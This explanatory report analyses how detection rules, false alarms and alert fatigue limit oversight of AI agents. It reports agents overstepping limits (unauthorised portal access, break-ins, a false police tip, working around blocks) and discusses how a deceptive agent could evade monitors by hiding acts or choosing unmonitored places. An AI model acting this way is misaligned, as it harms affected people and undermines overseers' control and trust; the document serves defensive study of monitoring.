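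Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem to argue that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than misses do. Let I mean that an act is bad and A that the detector raises an alarm. Tests of a detector measure P(A | I), the chance of an alarm when an act is bad, but the person reading an alarm needs P(I | A), the chance that the act is bad given the alarm.

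An alarm can come about in two ways. A bad act occurs and sets it off with probability P(I) × P(A | I), and a harmless act does so with probability P(not I) × P(A | not I). Dividing the first by the sum of both gives

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)].

When bad acts are rare, P(I) is tiny and P(not I) is almost 1, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones, despite a high detection rate.

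Suppose a company's agents perform a million actions a day, of which 10 are bad. A detector that catches 99% of bad actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

Catching 100% of bad acts instead of 99% would add one true alarm every ten days. Lowering the false alarm rate makes much more difference to the people reading the alarms.

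| Harmless acts flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |

Axelsson considered a small computer network with a million log entries and two attempted intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving ten entries. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. He doubted that detectors could reach such a low rate while catching at least half of all intrusions. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues' final classifier flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would be 500 flags per million harmless requests.

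### How false alarms add up across rules

A defender who adds a rule after every failure also adds that rule's false alarms. Suppose n rules each flag a share p of harmless acts, independently of one another. A harmless act gets past all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the share that at least one rule flags is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each rule flags 0.001% of harmless acts, it raises about ten false alarms a day out of a million such acts. Few people would object to any one of these rules.

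| Number of rules | Harmless acts flagged | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 50 | 0.05% | 500 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 3,110 | 3.1% | 30,600 |

The last row uses the number of rules in the main rule set of Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, as of spring 2026. With 200 rules, only about one alarm in 200 would be real, even if the rules caught all 10 bad acts.

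To bring the total back to ten false alarms a day, the defender would need each of the 200 rules to flag at most one harmless action in 20 million, or one every 20 days. Checking this for a new rule with 95% confidence would mean running it on about 60 million harmless actions without a false alarm, which would take this company two months.

Real rules often overlap, which reduces the number of false alarms if the system groups alarms about the same act. If all 200 rules flagged the same ten harmless acts a day, there would be only ten to investigate, compared with 2,000 if no two rules flagged the same act. Independent rules would flag almost 2,000. But rules that flag the same harmless acts probably look for similar things, so they may also catch the same bad acts and add little protection.

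Some rules are also much noisier than others. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, collected one week of alerts from one security program in a company's network and found that six rules had produced all 15,060. The total false alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates, so fixing a few noisy rules may do more good than refusing to add quiet ones.

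A new rule is worth adding if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of its false alarms. Ten false alarms a day at ten minutes each take 100 minutes, which costs $100 at $60 an hour, or $36,500 a year. That is too much to spend on preventing one $5,000 mistake a year, but it might be worth spending to save a live database. If defenders deal with their most common failures first, later rules will tend to prevent less harm but cost just as much to run.

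### What alarms do to the people who read them

The account of false alarms above assumes that staff check every alarm. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, defines alert fatigue partly by the share of alarms on which nobody makes a decision. When that share is high, adding rules can reduce the number of bad acts that staff find. This can happen, for example, if staff can check only 500 alarms a day and pick them at random.

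| | Before new rules | After new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bad acts flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 10 |
| False alarms | 400 | 2,000 |
| Share of alarms checked | 100% | 25% |
| Bad acts that staff find | 8 | 2.5 |

The new rules flag every bad act, yet staff find fewer than a third as many as before.

People may also pay less attention to the alarms they do read. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. He stated this only as a belief, but *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on security staff, cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common.

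For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 staff of security operations centres, the teams that review an organisation's alarms, and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detectors produced an overwhelming number of alerts. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false but they still had to look at them.

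Most of these alarms were what one interviewee called "benign triggers", where a rule matches what it was written to match but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a folding table described as a "drop table", which is also the database command for deleting a table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the team couldn't switch the rule off because it might catch a real one.

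Interviewees also complained that signature writers made some signatures too broad, trying to cover every form of a threat, and wrote others quickly for new threats and never found time to review them. The study is small, and its participants came mainly from security companies that the researchers could reach through existing contacts, so it is better evidence of how false alarms arise than of how common they are.

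Alahmadi and colleagues also describe a 2013 attack on Target, an American retailer. Its new $1.6 million detector flagged malware that was stealing customers' card details, and a team in Bangalore forwarded the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Staff had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Most security teams avoid such features because they don't trust the alarms enough to risk interrupting business. So false alarms can also leave defenders without the fast, automatic response that would be most useful against an AI agent.

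*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analyses 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre had a security team of nine and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these alerts, 0.01% were connected with successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers. The alerts still would not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so a typical company might have a different mix of alerts.

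Estimates of the share of false alarms vary widely. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) puts it at 51% of the more than 17,000 alerts a typical large company receives each week, far below the analyst's 99%. The estimates probably differ partly because some people count benign triggers and others don't. An overseer of AI agents should count them, because they take up staff time even when the rule worked well.

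Even staff who read alarms attentively make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees real alarms from their own centre. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. If the same accuracy applied to both kinds of alarm in the example with 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, staff would dismiss about two true alarms and take 170 false ones seriously.

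### Two updates that disabled the computers they protected

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a signature for the W32/Wecorl.a virus. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that day that the signature also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run. McAfee's program tried to delete or quarantine the file, and computers running one version of Windows XP restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

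McAfee had tested the signature, but a recent change to its testing process let the fault through, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. McAfee said the fault affected less than 0.5% of its business customers, while outside guesses went as high as 300,000 computers. Repairing that many, at an estimated 30 minutes each, would take 150,000 hours. eWEEK's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* reported that some emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without serious injuries.

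Many organisations used a central tool to send McAfee's updates to all their computers. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that the tool spread the bad signature faster but couldn't undo it, because the affected machines were no longer on the network.

The security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger outage on 19 July 2024. This time the new rules may have described the attack correctly, but they made computers crash. CrowdStrike's program reads its rules from separate files, so the company can add a rule without changing the program. The *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never looked for it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read beyond the end of its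 data. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike's automatic check had approved the rule because it also assumed 21 inputs, and the company didn't try the rule on a small group of customers first. Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). The outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again.

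In both cases, fast distribution turned one mistake into a widespread failure. CrowdStrike's outage also shows that a new rule can expose an old fault in the program that reads it. Any system powerful enough to stop a misbehaving agent can also, if it malfunctions, stop legitimate work.

### Honest agents that set off rules for attackers

Companies now also have to deal with alarms set off by ordinary AI agents. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex triggered rules written to catch human intruders, based on seven days of data from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Counted by the number of machines affected, 56.2% of blocks involved access to passwords and other credentials, and 28.8% involved running suspicious commands or programs.

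In one case, an agent automating a web browser decrypted data saved in the browser, much as a password thief would. In another, Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows tool that attackers also use. When a rule blocked it, the agent tried several variations over ten minutes and then switched to another tool, which a second rule blocked. Sophos also had to adjust a rule it had written more than five years earlier to catch disguised commands, because agents now format ordinary commands in a similar way.

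Sophos's examples show that honest agents can set off such rules, but nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from its data because it doesn't give the number of computers or the total number of agent actions. Sophos also couldn't establish the purpose of every blocked action, including an attempt by Cursor to make a script run whenever the computer started. It describes the data as a first look, and it has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells security products.

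Honest and misbehaving agents are likely to leave similar traces because they use the same tools and often the same credentials. Developers also want agents to keep trying when something fails, as intruders do. Most rules can detect the command but not the reason for it. *Detecting Shadow AI* encountered this problem with its harmless twins.

A rule can lose most of its value without anyone changing it if honest agents start to behave differently. Suppose one agent session in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, and in 90% of those sessions the agent switches tools after a block. If only 0.1% of honest sessions include such a switch, about 8% of the alarms from a rule that flags it are real. If honest agents become more persistent and switch tools after a block in 10% of sessions, only about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

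Sophos expects to adjust some rules to recognise known, legitimate agents. This makes sense for catching human intruders, but a company worried about deception by its own agents would exempt the programs it most needs to watch.

### Ways to reduce the number of alarms

Defenders usually deal with a noisy rule by adding an exception. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to Sigma and found that maintainers had added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. For example, upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus program kept triggering a rule that detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks. A maintainer stopped this by exempting every account that belongs to a machine instead of a person.

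Exceptions reduce detection, most of all when an attacker can easily qualify for them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U calculate that a program with no special privileges could meet 64.1% of the exceptions based on file names or locations. Maintainers were no quicker to withdraw an exception when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack, although there were only 71 such exceptions. People usually review a rule because it has raised an alarm, and an exception prevents the alarm that would prompt a review. The counts come from an automatic method. When one author checked a sample by hand, about 83% of the changes identified as new exceptions were correct.

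Rules also don't necessarily stabilize after repeated adjustment. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, studied 6,859 rules from Sigma and a collection run by the software company Splunk. A quarter to a third of the rules alternated between covering more attacks and raising fewer false alarms. These are public collections, so the study doesn't include changes that companies made to their own copies.

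Analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' study preferred rules they had designed for their own organisation that combined several sources of evidence. Such rules can be narrower without including an exception that an attacker could exploit. But writing them takes time and local knowledge, and a rule that closely fits one company is less useful to share with others.

Staged release limits the damage from a faulty rule. CrowdStrike now tries each new rule on a small group of machines before sending it to larger groups, and lets customers choose when they receive it. If the company had stopped the faulty update after the first 1% of the machines that crashed, 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, staged release makes everyone outside the first group wait longer for protection. A short trial also reveals crashes and floods of alarms much more easily than false alarms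 that accumulate slowly. A rule that raises ten false alarms a day across a company will probably raise none in a one-day trial on 1% of the company's activity.

Automated triage ranks alarms so that staff can read the most suspicious ones first. Uetz and colleagues tested a method that scores an alarm higher if, for instance, its type is rare or several different rules have flagged the same machine within a short time. Across eight sets of alerts, a true alarm ranked above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking only by the severity assigned to each rule. With 1,000 false alarms, an average true alarm would have about 80 of them ahead of it instead of 280.

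This would help a great deal with the workload, but staff may never get to a true alarm that is ranked low. The method assumes that attacks look unusual or set off several alarms together, and a careful agent's attack might do neither. *Cutting the Fuse* warns that statistical ranking often works badly when attackers use legitimate commands, and *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes using several language models for triage, notes that purely statistical systems can fail on new patterns. Most of Uetz and colleagues' data came from test networks, and although one week of alerts came from a real company, the attack in it was simulated.

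Defenders can also retire old rules. Of the rules that Long and Evans studied, 628 (about 9%) had disappeared by April 2026, though some of those had merged into others. If an old attack returns after its rule is retired, there may be no other rule to catch it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U found that 84 attack techniques, a quarter of those in the collection, had only one Sigma rule each.

It is also hard to tell which rules are safe to remove. A rule that hasn't raised an alarm for years may be obsolete, or it may be the reason nobody tries that attack any more. As a compromise, an old rule could keep recording matches without alerting anyone, as some of Sophos's rules do. Staff could then investigate past matches if they had other reasons for suspicion, but the rule would no longer stop the act when it happened.

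## Harm before the first rule, and whether new failures run out

Even a precise rule cannot prevent the failure that prompted it, or any repeats that happen before defenders deploy it. Over several years, the harm from these failures depends on how many new kinds appear and how much damage each does before its rule is deployed.

Let K be the expected number of new kinds of failure in a year, r the number of times a day that each one recurs, W the exposure window in days, and d the damage from each act. Counting the first act as well as the repeats,

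expected harm before the rules exist = K × (1 + r × W) × d.

The formula assumes that all new kinds of failure are equally frequent and damaging, and that each rule works perfectly once in place. If the kinds differ, the defender can calculate (1 + r × W) × d for each and add the results.

Suppose a company's agents find twelve new ways to corrupt spreadsheets each year. After its first appearance, each kind of error recurs 20 times a day, and each corrupted file costs $50 to repair. If the company takes ten days to deploy a rule, each kind corrupts 201 files (the first plus 200 recurrences) and costs $10,050, or $120,600 a year for all twelve.

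Suppose a hospital's agent has a one in 20 chance each year of destroying the only copy of the patient records, which would cost $50 million. This can happen only once, so r is zero and W drops out of the formula.

| | Yearly harm, ten-day window | Yearly harm, one-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted spreadsheets | $120,600 | $12,600 |
| Destroyed patient records | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

Writing rules faster removes about 90% of the first harm and none of the second. The hospital would do better to keep another copy of the records where the agent can't reach it. If restoring that copy cost $100,000, the expected harm would fall to $5,000 a year, even if detection didn't improve.

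A rule written after one hospital's loss could still protect other hospitals, as long as they aren't all harmed at the same time. Human attackers usually reach their victims one after another, but 1,000 hospitals may receive the same new version of an agent on the same night. If it fails in all of them before morning, none can learn from the others.

### How long attackers use a flaw before anyone knows

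Software security has the best data on exposure windows. Nobody can recognise a zero-day attack by its signature while it is happening, so researchers have to measure these attacks in hindsight. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) summarise their 2012 study, in which they worked backwards from attacks that Symantec had since learned to recognise.

The researchers started with publicly known flaws and identified the malicious files that exploited each one. Symantec had a record of the programs downloaded on 11 million customers' computers since February 2008, including programs that nobody had yet judged to be malicious. If one of the malicious files appeared in this record before the flaw it exploited became public, attackers had used that flaw as a zero-day.

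Bilge and Dumitras found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had used the 18 flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. The average is probably too low, because the record doesn't go back before 2008. Users are often exposed for even longer, until a signature or patch reaches them.

This method can't find attacks that are still unknown. It also missed about eight zero-days a year that Symantec's analysts already knew of, including some that used polymorphic malware or were aimed at particular targets. The 18 it did find are therefore probably among the easier ones to trace.

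Most of these attacks lasted a long time but reached few computers. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000, and between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files exploiting these flaws appeared each day. Bilge and Dumitras think other attackers were reusing exploits already known to work.

This partly supports the case for rules, because if most attacks come after disclosure, signatures can stop most attacks even though they can't stop the first ones. But the first victims may suffer much greater losses. A zero-day could sell for as much as $500,000, so its owner had reason to save it for valuable targets. Stuxnet, a worm built to attack industrial control systems, used four zero-days. Some zero-day attacks also spread widely. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 of the machines in the study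 over more than two months before anyone detected it.

Zero-days have not become rare since then. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They think the number is stabilising. But they can only count attacks that somebody has noticed, so the total could stay level while hidden attacks increase.

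Attackers have also become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks begin before the patch is released. A few long-running zero-days can make the average negative even if many flaws are first attacked after their patches come out. Even so, a company that installed every patch within a month would have done so before the average first attack in 2018, but after it in 2025.

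Some attackers stay undetected for longer by choosing where to attack. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), espionage groups deliberately target routers and similar network equipment, which usually lacks the detection software that ordinary computers have. A deceptive agent might likewise prefer to act in places that nobody monitors.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. The shorter gap could reflect faster attacks or faster reporting. Rapid7, which sells security products, uses these figures to argue that companies should reduce their exposure in advance instead of relying on a quick response.

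### How long developers took to notice their agents' failures

No comparable data exist for AI agents, but developers disclosed several long delays in 2026. On 18 July, an Anthropic agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The agent had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among four categories of unintended behaviour.

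The agent's instructions were themselves a list of forbidden acts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Anthropic thinks the agent was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

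Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The harm was small because the police's system, which Anthropic didn't control, had marked the tip as spam and kept it from the investigators. Officials didn't explain why the system did this.

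The second case began when an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released in parliament.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | |
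| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 5 |

A better detector could have shortened only the first delay, because the other 34 days passed after OpenAI knew about the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI then wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and its response.

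Months later, people still disagreed about what had happened. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but in a public post later that month it said the model had retrieved some. The news site The Record examined archived versions of the portal and suggested that the agent might partly have been using guest access the site offered everyone. Bot Mutiny points out that this analysis came before OpenAI's post and so doesn't address the post's further claims. The right rule depends on which account is correct. For instance, a rule against bypassing a login wouldn't match an agent that never encountered a login.

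A third failure took even longer to find. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, records of what agents did, found three break-ins. A wider search then found a fourth, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January and which had gone unnoticed for more than five months.

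The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the size of the search. At that scale, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 100,000 would have raised about 4,800 false alarms, so finding the four incidents took much more than running a classifier once.

Discovery can be much faster when the victim notices. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI recognised that its own test was responsible about a week after the agents escaped, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

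Two companies disclosed these cases after looking for them, so the delays may not be typical. But the false tip and the Medicare breach each took about two months to find, and the published accounts contain no sign that either agent tried to hide its actions. An agent that did try could go unnoticed for much longer. Reviewing old transcripts works like Bilge and Dumitras's search of old downloads, and it requires a complete record that the agent can't alter.

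Anthropic has since built tools that, in the company's own tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. This is good evidence that the same failures would recur less often, but it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic would notice a different one.

### Does fixing flaws use up the supply?

If the number of possible failures is limited, each repair leaves fewer to find, and K should fall over time. Ranum thought Internet Explorer had already disproved this, since years of "Penetrate and Patch" had not made it secure. The best evidence for a decline comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security.

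In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) examined 15 versions of OpenBSD released over seven and a half years. For each reported vulnerability, they searched the code's history to find when the faulty lines first appeared. This let them separate flaws in the original code from flaws that programmers added later.

They found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer flaws in the original code over time. Fixing flaws does seem to use up the supply when the code stays the same, but slowly. Half of the flaws present at the start remained unreported for at least 2.6 years.

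New code partly offset this progress. At the end of the study, 61% of the system's code was unchanged since the first version, and 62% of the reported flaws came from that version. The newer 39% therefore accounted for the other 38%, even though people had had less time to search it. Reports can also fall because fewer people are looking, although it is hard to see why they would lose interest only in the older code.

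Suppose programmers add a new flaws each year and defenders remove a share f of those that remain. The number of flaws then settles at the point where additions and removals balance:

flaws remaining in the long run = a / f.

| | Flaws added each year | Share removed each year | Flaws remaining in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 10% | 500 |
| AI helps to find flaws | 50 | 40% | 125 |
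| AI also helps to write four times as much code | 200 | 40% | 500 |

In this example, finding flaws four times as fast makes the system much safer only if the amount of new code doesn't grow at the same rate. The number of ways an AI agent can fail may grow even without new code, because its developers keep giving it new tools and replacing its model.

A study of secret vulnerabilities gives another reason to expect a large supply. The RAND Corporation's *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes data that Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained on more than 200 vulnerabilities that people had found and kept private. On average, 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Almost 40% were still secret at the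 time of the study.

Somebody else had only about a 5.7% chance a year of finding any given one of these flaws, or about one in three over 6.9 years. If all flaws were equally easy to find, and outsiders found 100 a year in the same programs, a 5.7% overlap would imply about 1,750 flaws in total (100 / 0.057). Flaws aren't equally easy to find, so this is only an illustration, but low overlap generally means that many flaws are still undiscovered.

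Ablon and Bogart concluded that disclosing a flaw might give only modest protection, because an attacker probably knows about different ones. Building a working exploit took a median of 22 days, so a serious attacker could probably obtain an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Their sample consisted of flaws that people had chosen to keep secret, which may be harder to rediscover than most. The data also come from a time when people did most of the searching. If many people now search with similar AI models, they may find the same flaws much more often, and fixing a flaw would then be more likely to remove one that an attacker knows about.

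AI has made searching for software vulnerabilities more productive. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 had been recorded by mid-November, and that the security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026.

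The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. If the total more than doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws more than doubles too. At that share, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 recorded flaws.

Defenders are also finding flaws much faster than they fix them, and the supply of flaws doesn't shrink until someone repairs them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to software maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Maintainers may have received many of the reports recently, and may have fixed some without the list showing it.

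It is too early to tell whether the surge means that AI is clearing a backlog of old mistakes or that the supply is too large to clear. If AI is clearing a backlog, reports about old, unchanged code should soon start to fall, as they did for OpenBSD. The total number of reports can't settle the question, but researchers could find out by repeating Ozment and Schechter's method.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

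A defender with a log of past failures can estimate how often the next one will be of a new kind. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all recorded failures.

Suppose a company has recorded 30 incidents with its agents.

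| Times each kind appears | Number of kinds | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 4 | 8 |
| Four times | 2 | 8 |
| Eight times | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 30 |

Six kinds appear only once among the 30 incidents, so the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 6/30, or 20%. This works because, if we treat each of the 30 in turn as the next to happen, it is new only when none of the other 29 is of the same kind, which is true of six incidents.

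The same reasoning can be put in symbols. If each incident has a chance pᵢ of being of kind i, independently of the others, then the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n incidents is

Σ n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1).

Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1), which is exactly the expected chance that the nth incident is of a new kind. The company doesn't need to know the individual chances or how many kinds exist.

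If the agents make only honest mistakes and the company writes a perfect rule for each of the 13 kinds, it can expect to prevent about 80% of future incidents. At the previous rate of 30 incidents a year, about six would get through in the next year, so K in the harm formula would be at most about six. However, 30 incidents is a very small sample, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the share that gets through runs from 0% to about 43%.

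The estimate also doesn't show how soon new failures will run out. The table below compares two companies that both start with a 20% chance that an incident is of a rare kind. One has 10 rare kinds, each with a 2% chance, and the other has 1,000, each with a 0.02% chance.

| | New kind after 100 incidents | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rare kinds | 2.7% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
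| 1,000 rare kinds | 19.6% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

The second company could write rules for years and see little improvement. The low rate of rediscovery in Ablon and Bogart's data suggests that software vulnerabilities, at least, are more like that company's failures. The estimate also gives all incidents equal weight, even though one of the rare kinds could be the loss of the only copy of the patient records.

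Whether new kinds of failure run out also depends on what counts as one kind. Anthropic sorted its agents' unintended actions into four categories, but described most of them as forms of "persistence", in which an agent works around an obstacle instead of stopping. A log that used only that label would contain hardly any kinds seen just once. For judging rules, it makes sense to treat two failures as the same kind if one practical rule would stop both, and "stop agents from being persistent" isn't a practical rule.

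Counting incidents is difficult too. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, a public collection, has recorded 30 incidents since 2022. OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside websites. If the company in the example had recorded 53 such uploads as a single incident, listing them separately would raise its total from 30 to 82. With the same six kinds seen once, the estimate would drop from 20% to 7%, even though the agents had behaved no differently.

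### Why an adaptive agent makes the estimate unreliable

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones, with the same probabilities. Even honest agents don't fully meet this assumption. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's document repository, for example, new forms of failure kept appearing because the files kept changing. An adaptive agent violates it more directly, because a new rule makes the agent less likely to repeat recorded failures and more likely to try something else.

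Let u be the Good–Turing estimate and s the fraction of blocked attempts that lead the agent to a new kind of act that nobody catches. If rules block every recorded kind, the share of attempts that end in harm is

u + s × (1 − u).

| Blocked attempts that lead to a new kind | Harmful outcomes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 25% | 40 |
| 50% | 60 |
| All | 100 |

The estimate from the log is 20% in every row because the company collected the log before the rules existed, so it contains no information about s. In the last row, the rules prevent every known failure but no harmful outcomes. Some attackers already work in a similar way. Mawson cites an Anthropic report on a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents automatically rebuilt their malware whenever security software detected it.

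Collecting a new log after the rules are in place doesn't solve the problem. If each kind of failure gets through once before a rule stops it, a log of the failures that get through will contain each kind exactly once. The estimate will then be 100%, even if the rules block nearly all attempts. The company would also have to record blocked attempts and decide whether to count an agent's ten tries at the same blocked command as one attempt or ten.

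Concealment biases the estimate the other way, making it too low. Suppose the agent in the first example had also carried out ten more harmful acts, each of a new kind, and hidden them all. The full log would have 40 incidents and 16 kinds seen once, giving an estimate of 40% instead of 20%. An agent could also save a serious failure for a better opportunity and repeat a few minor ones until the log contained no kind seen only once. The estimate would then be zero just before the serious failure.

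A defender can still use the estimate as a baseline for detecting adaptation. In the example, the company would expect about 20 of the next 100 attempts to be of new kinds. If rules block the other 80 and the company then finds 60 failures of new kinds, that is 40 more than expected. Dividing 40 by the 80 blocked attempts gives an estimate of 50% for s. This estimate would be misleading if the company had changed the agent's model or tools in the meantime, since those changes could also produce new kinds of failure. It would be too low if the agent hid some of its substitutes.

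## How spammers and filters adapted to each other

The harm an adaptive attacker can do depends partly on whether the attacker or the defender changes faster. Spam is an unusually well-documented example, because researchers have kept millions of old messages along with the filters people used against them. Spammers had a strong reason to adapt, since they earn nothing from a message nobody sees.

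### From hand-written rules to word counts

Early filters relied on rules that people wrote by hand. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) recalls spending about six months on them. Simple rules worked well at first. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and flagged 1.2% of legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to recognise, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. Graham thought most users would find losing a legitimate message about ten times as bad as receiving a spam.

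He then had a program compare about 4,000 spams with about 4,000 legitimate messages. If a word occurs b times in the spam and g times in the legitimate mail, the program estimates the chance that a message containing it is spam as

p = b / (b + 2g).

Doubling g makes the filter less likely to block legitimate mail. To score a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose p is furthest from 0.5 and multiplies their odds, p / (1 − p).

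Suppose the message is "Click tonight for a cheap mortgage", and that only three of its words tell the filter anything.

| Word | Times in spam | Times in legitimate mail | p | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click | 760 | 20 | 0.95 | 19 |
| mortgage | 360 | 20 | 0.90 | 9 |
| tonight | 20 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

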